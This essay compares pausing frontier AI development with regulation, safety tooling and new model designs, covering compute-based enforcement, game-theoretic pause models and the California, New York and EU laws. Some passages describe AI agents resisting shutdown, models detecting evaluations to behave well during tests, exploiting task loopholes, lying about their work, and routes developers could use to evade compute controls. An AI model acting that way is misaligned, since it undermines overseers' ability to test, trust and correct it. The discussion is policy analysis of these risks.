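# Regulation, Safety Tools and Safer Model Designs as Alternatives to Pausing AI Development

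## The choice between a pause and responsible development

Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models, which learn patterns from large amounts of text, images and other data and can then write, program and answer questions on many subjects. Some people who worry about where this leads want a pause, which would halt the training of AI systems above some level of capability for a fixed time or until developers meet a condition. Others would let development continue and make it safer through regulation, tooling or architectural change. Regulation places legal duties on those who build or use AI, backed by penalties, orders or liability. Tooling is the software and procedures added around a model to test, filter, monitor, document or audit it. Architectural change means building or training the model differently so that some failures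 become less likely or impossible.

The public argument began with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The halt was to be "public and verifiable" and to include every key developer. If the labs would not agree quickly, the letter called on governments to impose a moratorium. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories in the first days, among them Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. By 5 May the institute had counted 27,565, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, whom its staff had consulted on the text.

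The request for a pause was narrower than much of the reaction to it suggested. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute explained that AI research in general could continue, as could the use of products already on the market. The institute suggested using training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, as a proxy for how powerful a system is. As a precedent, it cited biologists who halted experiments with recombinant DNA and then, at the 1975 Asilomar conference, prohibited some of them and wrote safety rules for the rest.

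No pause followed. On 30 May the Future of Life Institute (2023) saw "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown". By September, according to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't*, the letter's organiser, Anthony Aguirre, was talking about "slowing down" AI through a British safety summit. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the research group's capability index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before.

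For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec wrote to 143 early signatories, heard from 37 and interviewed 21. The group was small and self-selected, but almost nobody in it had signed with much hope of a six-month halt. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed even though he disagreed with nearly every line of the letter. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, gave the reason most relevant here: "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will."

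Besides a pause, the letter called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, audits and certification, liability for harm, and public money for technical safety research. Three weeks later, the Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) turned most of this into detailed recommendations. Accredited outside auditors would have to certify high-risk systems before release. Companies would get access to large amounts of computing power only after a full risk assessment. Developers of general-purpose systems would be strictly liable for harm, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. The paper also contrasted nearly $100 billion of private AI investment in 2022 with an estimated 100 people working full-time on AI safety.

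The two camps agreed on most of an agenda but disagreed about timing. The institute admitted that six months might not be enough to carry out its recommendations, but thought a pause "would hold the moving target still" while lawmakers began. Its critics thought that law and research could catch up while development continued, or that the institute was focused on the wrong problem.

### Replies from those who rejected a pause

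In the R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause*, Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market think tank in Washington, argued with Brent Orrell and Chris Meserole that much of the necessary law already existed. They pointed to civil rights law, which still applies when a lender discriminates by software, as well as consumer protection, agencies' power to recall defective products, and judge-made common law. Lawmakers could add new rules for "actual, rather than anticipated, problems". They warned that a pause would delay medical uses such as the early detection of strokes and cancers, and that democracies might lose their lead over China. The Future of Life Institute responded to the concern about China by arguing that six months is too short for anyone to catch up.

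At an event that Thierer described in the Technology Liberation Front's *On Pausing AI* (2023), the prominent AI scientists Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun similarly argued that governments should deal with risky applications and leave the underlying technology alone.

This works well for harms whose victims can sue. A court can compensate a rejected borrower, but it has no useful remedy after a model has helped somebody start an epidemic. A policy of waiting for actual problems makes sense only if the first one is survivable. Thierer has since gone further, and in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2025) he made the case for a pause on AI regulation to a committee of the US House of Representatives.

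Ashley Casovan and Var Shankar of the Responsible AI Institute, which develops assessment schemes for AI systems, urgently wanted new rules. In *Generative AI Needs Guardrails, Not a Pause*, they argued that a halt would fail because research would continue in secret, bad actors would press ahead without strong government oversight, which barely existed, and useful work, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, would stop. The last reason is overstated, since the letter covered only training runs beyond GPT-4. The second is better, but it also weakens the case for new rules, because a government too weak to stop a handful of companies from training very large models will also struggle to police what thousands of companies do with them. Casovan and Shankar did endorse the letter's calls for shared safety protocols and independent audits.

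The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper in which Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors had warned about large language models. The four responded sharply in their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the "AI pause" letter* (2023). They objected that talk of "powerful digital minds" drew attention away from harms already under way: worker exploitation, data theft, the rapid spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They argued that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders", and wanted companies to disclose their training data and model architectures and take responsibility for their products' outputs.

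This charge was somewhat unfair to the institute's programme as a whole, since its policy paper discussed discrimination and disinformation at the outset and used a biased credit-scoring system as an example. But the charge does hold against the pause itself, because halting work on GPT-4's successors would not have helped people whom GPT-4 or much simpler systems were already harming.

### Carvão's middle path

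Paulo Carvão, a former IBM executive at the Harvard Kennedy School, tried to reconcile these positions in *The Dual Imperative* (2024). He calls the choice between unregulated progress and a slowdown a false one. In his view, law should address present harms, while catastrophic risks require technical invention beyond today's most capable models. He argues that law should also give companies a reason to fund that invention.

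Carvão calls it "naïve" to expect companies, investors and states to interrupt their progress. But the models they are building have an unsolved alignment problem, which means that a system's aims and conduct may not match what its developers and users intend. For example, a system can interpret its objective differently from the people who set it. The danger grows with agents, AI systems that take actions over many steps, because an agent with the wrong goal might gather resources or resist shutdown to reach it. Carvão therefore looks to different kinds of model, such as liquid neural networks, objective-driven AI and generative flow networks. He writes that funding for this research depends on policy, while its use in products depends on incentives. Rules that reward safety would supply those incentives, and safer products would attract more users, which would bring in more investment.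 He cites social media as a warning, because American law shielded the platforms from liability for what users posted and left them little reason to change.

The link between regulation and new model designs is weak. Carvão surveys the European Union's AI Act, the US executive order of 2023 and a Chinese draft regulation. As he describes them, they call for risk assessments, documentation, testing and, in the American case, more investment in safety research. None of them requires a new kind of model, so a company could comply with all three by testing existing kinds more thoroughly.

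Carvão's plan also depends on timing. He grants that his three examples have trouble with generality, scale and complexity, and if capabilities arrive before the inventions do, his plan has no way to slow development. The letter also called for laws and technical research, so his plan differs mainly in leaving out the pause.

The formula has proved popular, perhaps because it requires little of those who adopt it. *Governance at a Crossroads* (2025), by Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues, made it more specific by proposing a public-private partnership to set standards and a market of firms to audit compliance. A year later Walker, Google's president of global affairs, also rejected a "false choice" in favour of a "middle way". Walker's *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (2026) proposed an industry-backed body under federal oversight to set standards for the most advanced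 models and verify voluntary audits, whereas the Future of Life Institute had wanted mandatory ones.

### How developers make a model, and where each route acts

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages of building a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers first collect data, much of it from the internet, and clean it, removing duplicates and some harmful material. In the next stage, pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside it, called weights, whenever the model makes an error. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge.

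Further training then shapes how the model behaves, mainly through reinforcement learning, in which developers reward outputs they want and penalise those they do not. The reward may be based on people's preferences or on a check, such as whether a piece of code runs. Developers alternate this training with testing until the model meets their specifications.

Before release, developers build the model into a larger system. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat interface and web access. These systems may also include a filter, a separate model that reads prompts or answers and blocks dangerous ones. Some companies offer access only over the internet, while others publish the weights for anyone to download. To make an agent, developers connect the model to tools such as a browser, memory and a computer, and let it plan and act with far less human supervision.

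| Stage | Pause | Regulation | Tooling | Architectural change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | No direct effect | Duty to disclose sources | Removal of private or dangerous material | Different material to learn from |
| Pretraining | Halt above a compute threshold | Duties that begin at a compute threshold | Records of training runs | A different kind of model or training goal |
| Reinforcement learning | Halt only if the threshold counts this stage | Duty to assess risks | Monitoring of training | Different rewards |
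| Testing | Time to develop better tests | Compulsory tests and outside audits | The tests themselves | Models that are easier to inspect |
| Release | No effect on models already trained | Certification, conditions or a ban | Filters and access controls | Limits inside the model |
| Use by agents | No effect on agents already in use | Liability and incident reports | Monitoring and restricted permissions | Agents with narrower goals or powers |

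The pause proposed in 2023 would have applied essentially only to large training runs. That made sense when the largest run produced the best model. According to Bengio and colleagues, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from further training of the base model and from extra computation while the model is answering. A halt on pretraining alone would allow both to continue.

Developers can add safety tools at several stages, and can even put a filter on a finished model. They now layer these safeguards so that one failure does less damage. Changes to a model's basic design have to come early, because changing a finished model's design means training it again, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

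### Institutional and catastrophic harms

Carvão sorts the harms into two kinds. Institutional harms arise when organisations use AI within existing relations of power. They include biased decisions, privacy violations, surveillance, and systems so opaque that nobody can say who is responsible for a mistake. Fraud with cloned voices belongs with these present harms. Because they are frequent and have identifiable victims, courts and regulators can address them case by case.

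Carvão groups catastrophic risks under four headings from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit: malicious use, competitive races that push unsafe systems onto the market, accidents inside organisations, and loss of control over AI systems more intelligent than people. In 2024 he judged the extreme versions unlikely given the state of the technology, and asked how much time was left. The answer has been changing. Bengio and colleagues report that during 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Models also became better at distinguishing tests from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability before release.

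Policymakers face what the same report calls an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may lock in bad rules, but if they wait for proof, they may leave people exposed to harm. Proof of institutional harms is mostly available already, whereas conclusive proof of catastrophic harms might come only when a catastrophe happens.

Present harms and catastrophic risks overlap. Carvão lists disinformation among the catastrophic risks, under malicious use, though he calls it a present danger. Some remedies also address both. The Center for AI Safety's *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms* argues that better liability law could redress bias and misinformation while pushing companies to put safety first. This is a reason to doubt any plan that uses law only for present harms and leaves future ones to engineers.

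### Four questions for every route

A moratorium, a statute, a filter and a new kind of model are hard to compare, so it helps to ask the same questions about each.

The choice between a pause and responsible development depends partly on which harms each measure would stop. An audit for racial bias will not reveal whether a model can help design a pathogen, and a halt to new training would not remove a biased product already on sale.

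A safety measure may require money, cause delay or sacrifice benefits, such as the medical advances that Thierer feared would be lost. It may also make a model slower or less capable. Researchers use the terms "safety cost" and "alignment tax" for what developers give up to gain a safety property.

A pause and its alternatives differ in who can be made to adopt them. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute said its pause concerned "a very small pool of actors". Rules for everyday uses of AI must apply to far more people. Safeguards on a model with published weights constrain only those who choose to keep them, because anyone who downloads the model can try to remove them and the developer cannot recall it.

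Computing power is the easiest thing for outsiders to check, because it is measurable and, as the institute's policy paper noted, the supply chain for advanced chips is highly centralised. Conduct inside a company is much harder to see. Bengio and colleagues found that the public and policymakers know little about how developers build, safeguard and test most advanced models, and least about those that companies use only internally.

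## How a pause would work and what it would gain

Most proposals for a pause since 2023 define their limit in terms of computing power. They differ more over what should start and end the pause. Those two conditions largely determine how much a pause could gain and how long it would last.

### Pauses with a date, a trigger or a condition

The six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter would have ended on a fixed date, regardless of what anyone had learned by then. A fixed term limits the losses from a pause and lets companies plan, but safety research does not produce results on a schedule. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has since proposed a far longer pause in its Plan A. As *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes the plan, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They would pause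 development in 2035, with models at the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. No government has adopted the plan.

A pause could instead begin when a test finds that a model has dangerous abilities. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, proposed such a scheme in *Coordinated pausing*. Developers test their frontier models for abilities such as finding software flaws or designing biological weapons. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops work on similar models, restricts access to similar ones already on the market and withholds related research. Other developers are told of the failure and do the same. The first developer then isolates the model, studies why it failed and adds safeguards, and work resumes only when the results meet a safety threshold. Public pressure alone might be enough to make developers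 comply, or they could sign a contract, share one auditor or be required by law to take part.

This interferes little with development until there is evidence of danger, which is why it appeals to people who dislike a general moratorium. In a survey that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% of 51 experts agreed that labs should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The difficulty is deciding what counts as "sufficiently" dangerous. Alaga and Schuett leave open what score counts as a failure, and how similar another company's model must be before that company has to stop. The pause also won't be triggered if the model recognises the test and behaves well during it.

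Anthropic revived the idea in 2026, when it wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did so too. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, found an obstacle in American antitrust law, under which courts ordinarily condemn an agreement among competitors to restrict output without asking why they made it. The features that would make a pause credible, such as commitments, verification and penalties for leaving, are also good evidence that an agreement exists. Separate contracts with a shared auditor would be easier to defend. A lab that pauses alone runs little legal risk but achieves little. A law requiring the pause would remove most of the problem, but in June 2026 Felstead saw no sign of one coming.

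The third approach has no end date. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and strong public support. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also listed the political strategist Steve Bannon among the signatories. By June 2026 the institute reported 134,015 signatures, nearly five times as many as the 2023 letter had collected in its first six weeks.

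In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) turned the same demand into a draft treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to kill everyone. The halt they propose could last decades. Possible conditions for lifting it include a research field with years of success on alignment problems, a consensus that its methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under global monitoring.

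*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill that US lawmakers Sanders and Casar unveiled in September 2026, would prohibit superintelligence permanently and pause advanced development until a new federal agency has working rules. Its definition of superintelligence covers any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. A prosecutor could argue that some models already on sale qualify. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that employees of leading AI companies supported the bill but that it faced "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress.

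The next day, Aguirre (2026) responded in *Statement*, on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, to world leaders' speeches at the United Nations. He welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but wanted practical solutions. Street protest remains small. In November, hundreds of people marched in London for a pause, according to Anadolu's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*. In October, KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) covered a rally outside OpenAI's headquarters, part of a nationwide protest. PauseAI Deutschland's *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel* (2026) reported about 90 people at the Brandenburg Gate, though the group also said 153 professors had backed an appeal for an international agreement. The campaign for a ban has far more supporters than in 2023, but no halt is in force anywhere.

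### Defining the ban, finding the chips and punishing violations

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how governments could enforce a halt. Its proposed "Compute Pause Button" would consist of a large bureaucracy and a good deal of new hardware.

Governments would first define what they ban. Al Ramiah and colleagues choose training compute as the measure because officials can check it before a dangerous model exists, whereas tests find only the dangers their designers thought of. Regulatory proposals often set the threshold at 10²⁵ operations. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues is stricter, prohibiting training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requiring approval and monitoring for those above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the treaty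 would forbid training an equally capable model by the same method.

A fixed limit on training computation becomes less effective as developers learn to train more efficiently. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it falls a hundredfold in a little over four years, and a run small enough to need no approval could then produce a model as capable as one trained today with the prohibited amount of computation. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have experts lower the limit whenever a model reached a known level of performance with less computation. Scher and colleagues would go further and prohibit research into better training methods, though they admit that this is "normally a bad idea".

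Next, officials have to find the chips. Each advanced chip would receive a cryptographic identifier at the factory, and a central registry would record every later owner and location. Inspectors would also track the few machines that can make such chips, and cloud companies would check the identity and purpose of large customers, much as banks do. These measures work best for future chips. To find existing ones, Scher and colleagues would have police and intelligence agencies search sales records, monitor electricity use and listen to whistleblowers. They would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

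Inspectors then have to establish what the chips are doing. Under a scheme called offline licensing, each chip receives a budget of operations and stops working when the budget runs out. The owner must then ask the authority for a new licence, and the authority can refuse during a pause. The scheme works even if the chip has no internet connection. Auditors compare the licences with the data centre's logs and make surprise visits. In a more ambitious design, a small supervising processor sits beside each chip in a sealed case and attaches a "receipt" to every intermediate result. An auditor could add up the receipts to tell how much computation went into a finished model. Until such devices exist, Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuous physical access.

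Al Ramiah and colleagues propose punishing violations with fines, trade sanctions, seizure of chips and loss of access to chipmaking equipment. They point out that the US Treasury fined TD Bank $1.3 billion in 2024 for failures in its customer checks. Sanders and Casar would add up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. States are harder to punish. Sanctions did not bring North Korea back into the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty after it announced its withdrawal in 2003. Scher and colleagues would start with diplomacy and sanctions, but would let members of their proposed treaty escalate to disrupting a rogue project directly.

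| Measure | Effect | Time to deploy, as estimated in 2025 | How a developer could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing | A chip stops when its budget runs out | Within a year, through a software update | Forge a licence or alter the chip's software |
| Limits on connecting chips | Clusters stay too small for a large run | Less than a year | Spread the training over many sites |
| Counters in sealed hardware | A run halts at the ceiling | Several years | Split one run into many small ones |
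| Locked models | Weights stay encrypted until an authority releases them | One to five years | Use the model inside the company |

The measures that governments could introduce soonest are the easiest to evade. Limits on connections between chips are already becoming less effective. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Google DeepMind research in which training spread over distant sites produced comparable models with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between chips. Sealed counters would be harder to tamper with, but auditors would still have to notice when many small training runs were parts of a larger one.

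A chip registry also would not control how people use or modify models that already exist. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists three activities that a halt must be able to restrict: training, the further training that follows it, and inference, which means running a finished model. If a dangerous model already exists, a ban on new training runs comes too late, and the authorities have to control who runs the model and for what purpose. That would require much more intrusive controls, because the same chips serve ordinary customers. Enforcement therefore looks plausible against a few companies with enormous data centres, but unlikely to work against people improving models they already have.

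### Why its supporters want a complete stop

Defenders of a halt usually accept that it would be costly and difficult to enforce, but they think the alternatives rely on knowledge nobody has. Scher and colleagues point out that developers do not write a model's goals. Training adjusts hundreds of billions or trillions of weights, and nobody can read from them how the model will act in an unfamiliar situation, or edit them to give it a chosen set of preferences. Companies still struggle with easier problems. Users can talk models into giving answers the developers tried to prevent, and models sometimes exploit loopholes in their tasks or lie about what they have done.

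Supporters add that it may not be possible to learn from accidents in the usual way. Humanity could probably survive a war or an epidemic made worse by AI, but it would have no second attempt if a system became capable enough to take control permanently. Many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%, and Scher and colleagues argue that governments accept nothing close to that risk in nuclear power or other industries. They want to stop well short of the size of training run at which a dangerous ability would appear, because nobody can predict what that size is.

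Partial measures may also provide false comfort. If nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, a licensing agency's approval may show only that a company passed the available tests. Miotti (2026) adds in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should not wait for another "warning shot" before acting.

I would put more weight on the argument about irreversible errors than on the one about false comfort.

 

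The same ignorance makes it hard to decide whether the conditions for lifting a pause have been met. If experts can recognise a safe system well enough to decide that, they could also use the knowledge to judge a licence application. A long pause would still have one advantage, since researchers could build up a record of predictions and results over years instead of judging each new model in weeks.

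How much risk a pause would remove depends on what happens during and after it. Gan built a mathematical scenario of two rival countries, using the AI Futures Project's pessimistic judgements as inputs. If both race at full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 80%. A joint pause of 12 months, with safety research continuing, reduces it to 27%, and 24 months reduces it to 7%. Those results assume that the first country to reach the most advanced level ends the danger from both, perhaps by intervening against the other. If the second country instead completes its programme, the 24-month pause leaves the risk at 79%. The numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts, but they show that a temporary halt may achieve little if one participant later resumes carelessly.

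### Four objections and the replies to them

**Hardware piles up.** Factories can keep making chips while developers are forbidden to train on them. When the pause ends, developers can use the whole stock at once, and capabilities may jump. Researchers call this unused capacity a hardware overhang. In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months and research speed rises with its square root, so after a one-year pause developers have four times the computing power and restart at twice their former speed. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* extends the concern to software. If powerful AI is close, pausing improvements in software efficiency could make the later acceleration sharper, because developers would have enough hardware to run more AI researchers when it begins.

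Governments could avoid much of the jump by lifting the restrictions gradually. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows that a laboratory restarting a year late could follow its original path exactly with one eighth of its computing power, rather than the half it would previously have needed. The rest could go to safety research. Al Ramiah and colleagues would also limit chip production. Both replies are sound, but they require controls that outlast the pause. A short halt that expires without such controls, like the one requested in 2023, would not address the overhang.

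**Less careful developers gain ground.** Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. In Gan's scenario, a follower six months behind takes about twelve months to catch up with a halted leader, because it learns much of what it knows from the leader and has less to copy as the gap closes. Supporters of a pause reply that it must therefore include both countries, which raises the question of whether each could trust the other.

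Gan uses a simple game to estimate how reliable inspections must be to deter cheating. Each country values a joint pause at 2.5, an unrestricted race at 1.0 and a successful secret advance at 3.2. If inspectors catch a cheat in time with probability p, the country falls back to the race, so cheating is worth 1.0 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p). This is less than the value of the pause when p is above about 0.32. Inspectors who would catch only one cheat in three could therefore deter both sides, though a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three.

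The agreement becomes harder to enforce over time. As chips accumulate, the time a cheating follower needs to overtake the frozen leader falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. Inspectors must therefore work faster, which costs more. With Gan's assumed costs, the countries can afford fast enough inspection only until month 18.9. Halving the cost extends this to month 31.8, still well short of the five years in Plan A. The values are invented, but the conclusion that a long pause needs steadily better inspection does not depend on their exact size.

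**Benefits arrive later.** A halt would postpone medicines and other discoveries that require better models. One reply is that society has barely begun to use existing models. An interviewee of the podcaster Reed describes a large "product overhang" and thinks people could spend years learning to use them well. The treaty also exempts specialised AI, such as self-driving cars. These points address the fear of economic stagnation better than they address the harm to a patient with a fatal disease, who may die before a treatment delayed by five years arrives.

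Governments that gain the power to locate every advanced chip and question researchers about their work during a pause may be slow to give it up. Scher and colleagues concede that authoritarian governments could abuse these powers, and propose narrow legal authority, transparency and shared international control as safeguards. They also argue that the present course is worse, since a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave one to ten people with unrivalled power. That is a reason to accept some risk of abuse, but it does little to address the risk that the pause never ends, especially when ending it requires a scientific consensus that a few determined dissenters could block.

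### What happened after two pauses in biology

In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists worldwide to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers largely complied. The moratorium lasted about seven months, until the Asilomar rules replaced it in February 1975. These rules called for stricter laboratory containment for experiments judged more dangerous. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them within a few years, as the feared accidents did not happen. The pause did no obvious lasting damage to the field. Scientists produced human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and American regulators approved it as a medicine in 1982.

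It was also an unusually easy pause to keep, because the researchers were a small community, relied heavily on public grants and had little commercial money at stake. A halt to frontier AI would require companies to stop work on their most valuable products while rivals looked for a chance to overtake them.

The second case shows what happens when the boundaries stay in dispute. In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding experiments, known as gain-of-function research, that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The halt affected 21 projects, and officials later exempted ten. It applied only to federal money, so it could not stop privately funded or foreign work. In December 2017 the government lifted the halt and introduced a special review for risky proposals. But scientists continued to argue over which experiments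 the review should cover, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

Both pauses ended and left rules in place, which counts against the claim that a moratorium always becomes permanent. But neither required a worldwide inspection system, so they offer little evidence about whether governments would dismantle one.

### When a year's wait is worth its cost

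A simple calculation helps to locate the disagreement. Let b be the benefit lost by waiting a year, q the chance that the next step in development is disastrous, and L the loss if it is. Let r be the chance that a year's waiting reveals the danger, and f the share of development outside the pause. Waiting pays roughly when:

q × r × (1 − f) × L > b

The expected loss from going ahead is q × L. Waiting avoids only the part of this loss caused by problems that researchers discover in time, and only among developers who have stopped.

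Suppose that b is 1, q is 0.05 and L is 100, so a disaster would do as much harm as a hundred years of delay. If everyone joins the pause and r is 0.5, waiting avoids a loss of 2.5 and causes a loss of 1. If r is 0.1, waiting avoids a loss of just 0.5 and is not worthwhile. If r is 0.5 but half of development is outside the pause, waiting avoids a loss of 1.25 and is still worthwhile. The break-even value of r is 0.2 when everyone takes part and 0.4 when half do.

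Two people can therefore agree that the next step has a one-in-twenty chance of disaster and still disagree about a pause, because one expects a year of research to reveal much more than the other does. Little evidence exists to settle this disagreement. In Gan's scenario, a year of safety research at the ordinary rate removes about 64% of the danger at every later level of capability, which would make a pause look attractive. But Gan derived that rate from the AI Futures Project's judgement about how well a safety regime would work, and nobody has measured it.

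The formula also treats waiting as safe. Gan separates the danger of building a stronger model from the danger of using the current one, and a pause removes only the first. Criminals can keep misusing existing models, and society goes without whatever protection a better model might have provided. Researchers may also discover a danger without fixing it, and a government may ignore what they find.

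The value of f is also hard to choose. If the developers who stay outside the pause are the most reckless, they may do half of the development but account for much more than half of the risk, and that share may grow as staff and money move to them. A badly managed restart could raise q through the hardware overhang. Researchers may learn more from a year's pause if it begins when models are close to the dangerous level, but a pause that begins too late prevents nothing.

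The largest omission is how to choose L. Someone who counts all the future generations that extinction would prevent may set L at many millions, and then waiting is justified even if r is tiny. L will be smaller and b larger for someone who gives most weight to people alive now, particularly if they expect advanced AI to cure the diseases that would otherwise kill those people.

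## Laws that require disclosure and risk management

No government has ordered a pause, but the European Union, California and New York have passed laws aimed at the developers of the most powerful models. These laws require developers to write a plan for managing the dangers and to tell the authorities when something goes wrong, but they don't limit how capable a model may be.

The laws work in much the same way. They cover developers and models above a threshold, usually an amount of training compute. A covered developer must write a risk framework that explains how it will test for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. It must then report on each new model and notify the authorities of serious incidents, or face fines. A developer whose models all stay below the threshold is exempt from nearly all of these requirements.

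### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a frontier developer as anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model. The law places the heaviest duties on large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

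A large developer must publish a framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company decides that an ability is dangerous, which safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects its weights from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The law covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

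A developer must publish a report on a new frontier model's intended uses and restrictions by the time it releases the model. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation from large developers, but the statute sets no fine for smaller developers that fail to meet their reporting duties.

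SB 53 leaves each large developer to set its own level of acceptable risk, and the state can punish the company for breaking its own rules. This gives the company's lawyers a good reason to keep the rules vague. A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

A dispute in February 2026 shows the difficulty. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it rated as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had skipped safeguards that its own framework required for such a model, and so had broken SB 53. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. The Midas Project could make this complaint only because OpenAI's framework contained specific commitments.

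New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is similar. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026, according to Pozza, Scott and White in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have only 72 hours to disclose an incident. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, so New York may be able to correct mistakes without passing another statute.

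The amendments made the law much weaker. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, they cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. The amendments also adopted California's revenue test for large developers.

Both states face federal opposition. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes a White House executive order meant to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. The order cannot repeal state laws. Only Congress or a court can set them aside, and the bills that would do so were still proposals in early December 2026. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and the state may let developers follow an equivalent federal rule on reporting incidents instead.

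### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe, wherever the company is based. Since 2 August 2025, developers of new models have had to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models that were already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Developers of models with openly published weights are exempt from some of these duties.

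The Act imposes stricter duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained using more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that they will reach it, which can be well before training ends. They must test the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. A developer can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold that does.

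These duties are broad, so independent experts drafted a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to explain how developers can meet them. Developers who sign it agree to write a safety framework, decide in advance which risks they will accept, and give regulators a safety report on each model. Every signatory must examine four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also report incidents within deadlines that range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must still comply with the Act and find another way to prove that it does. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

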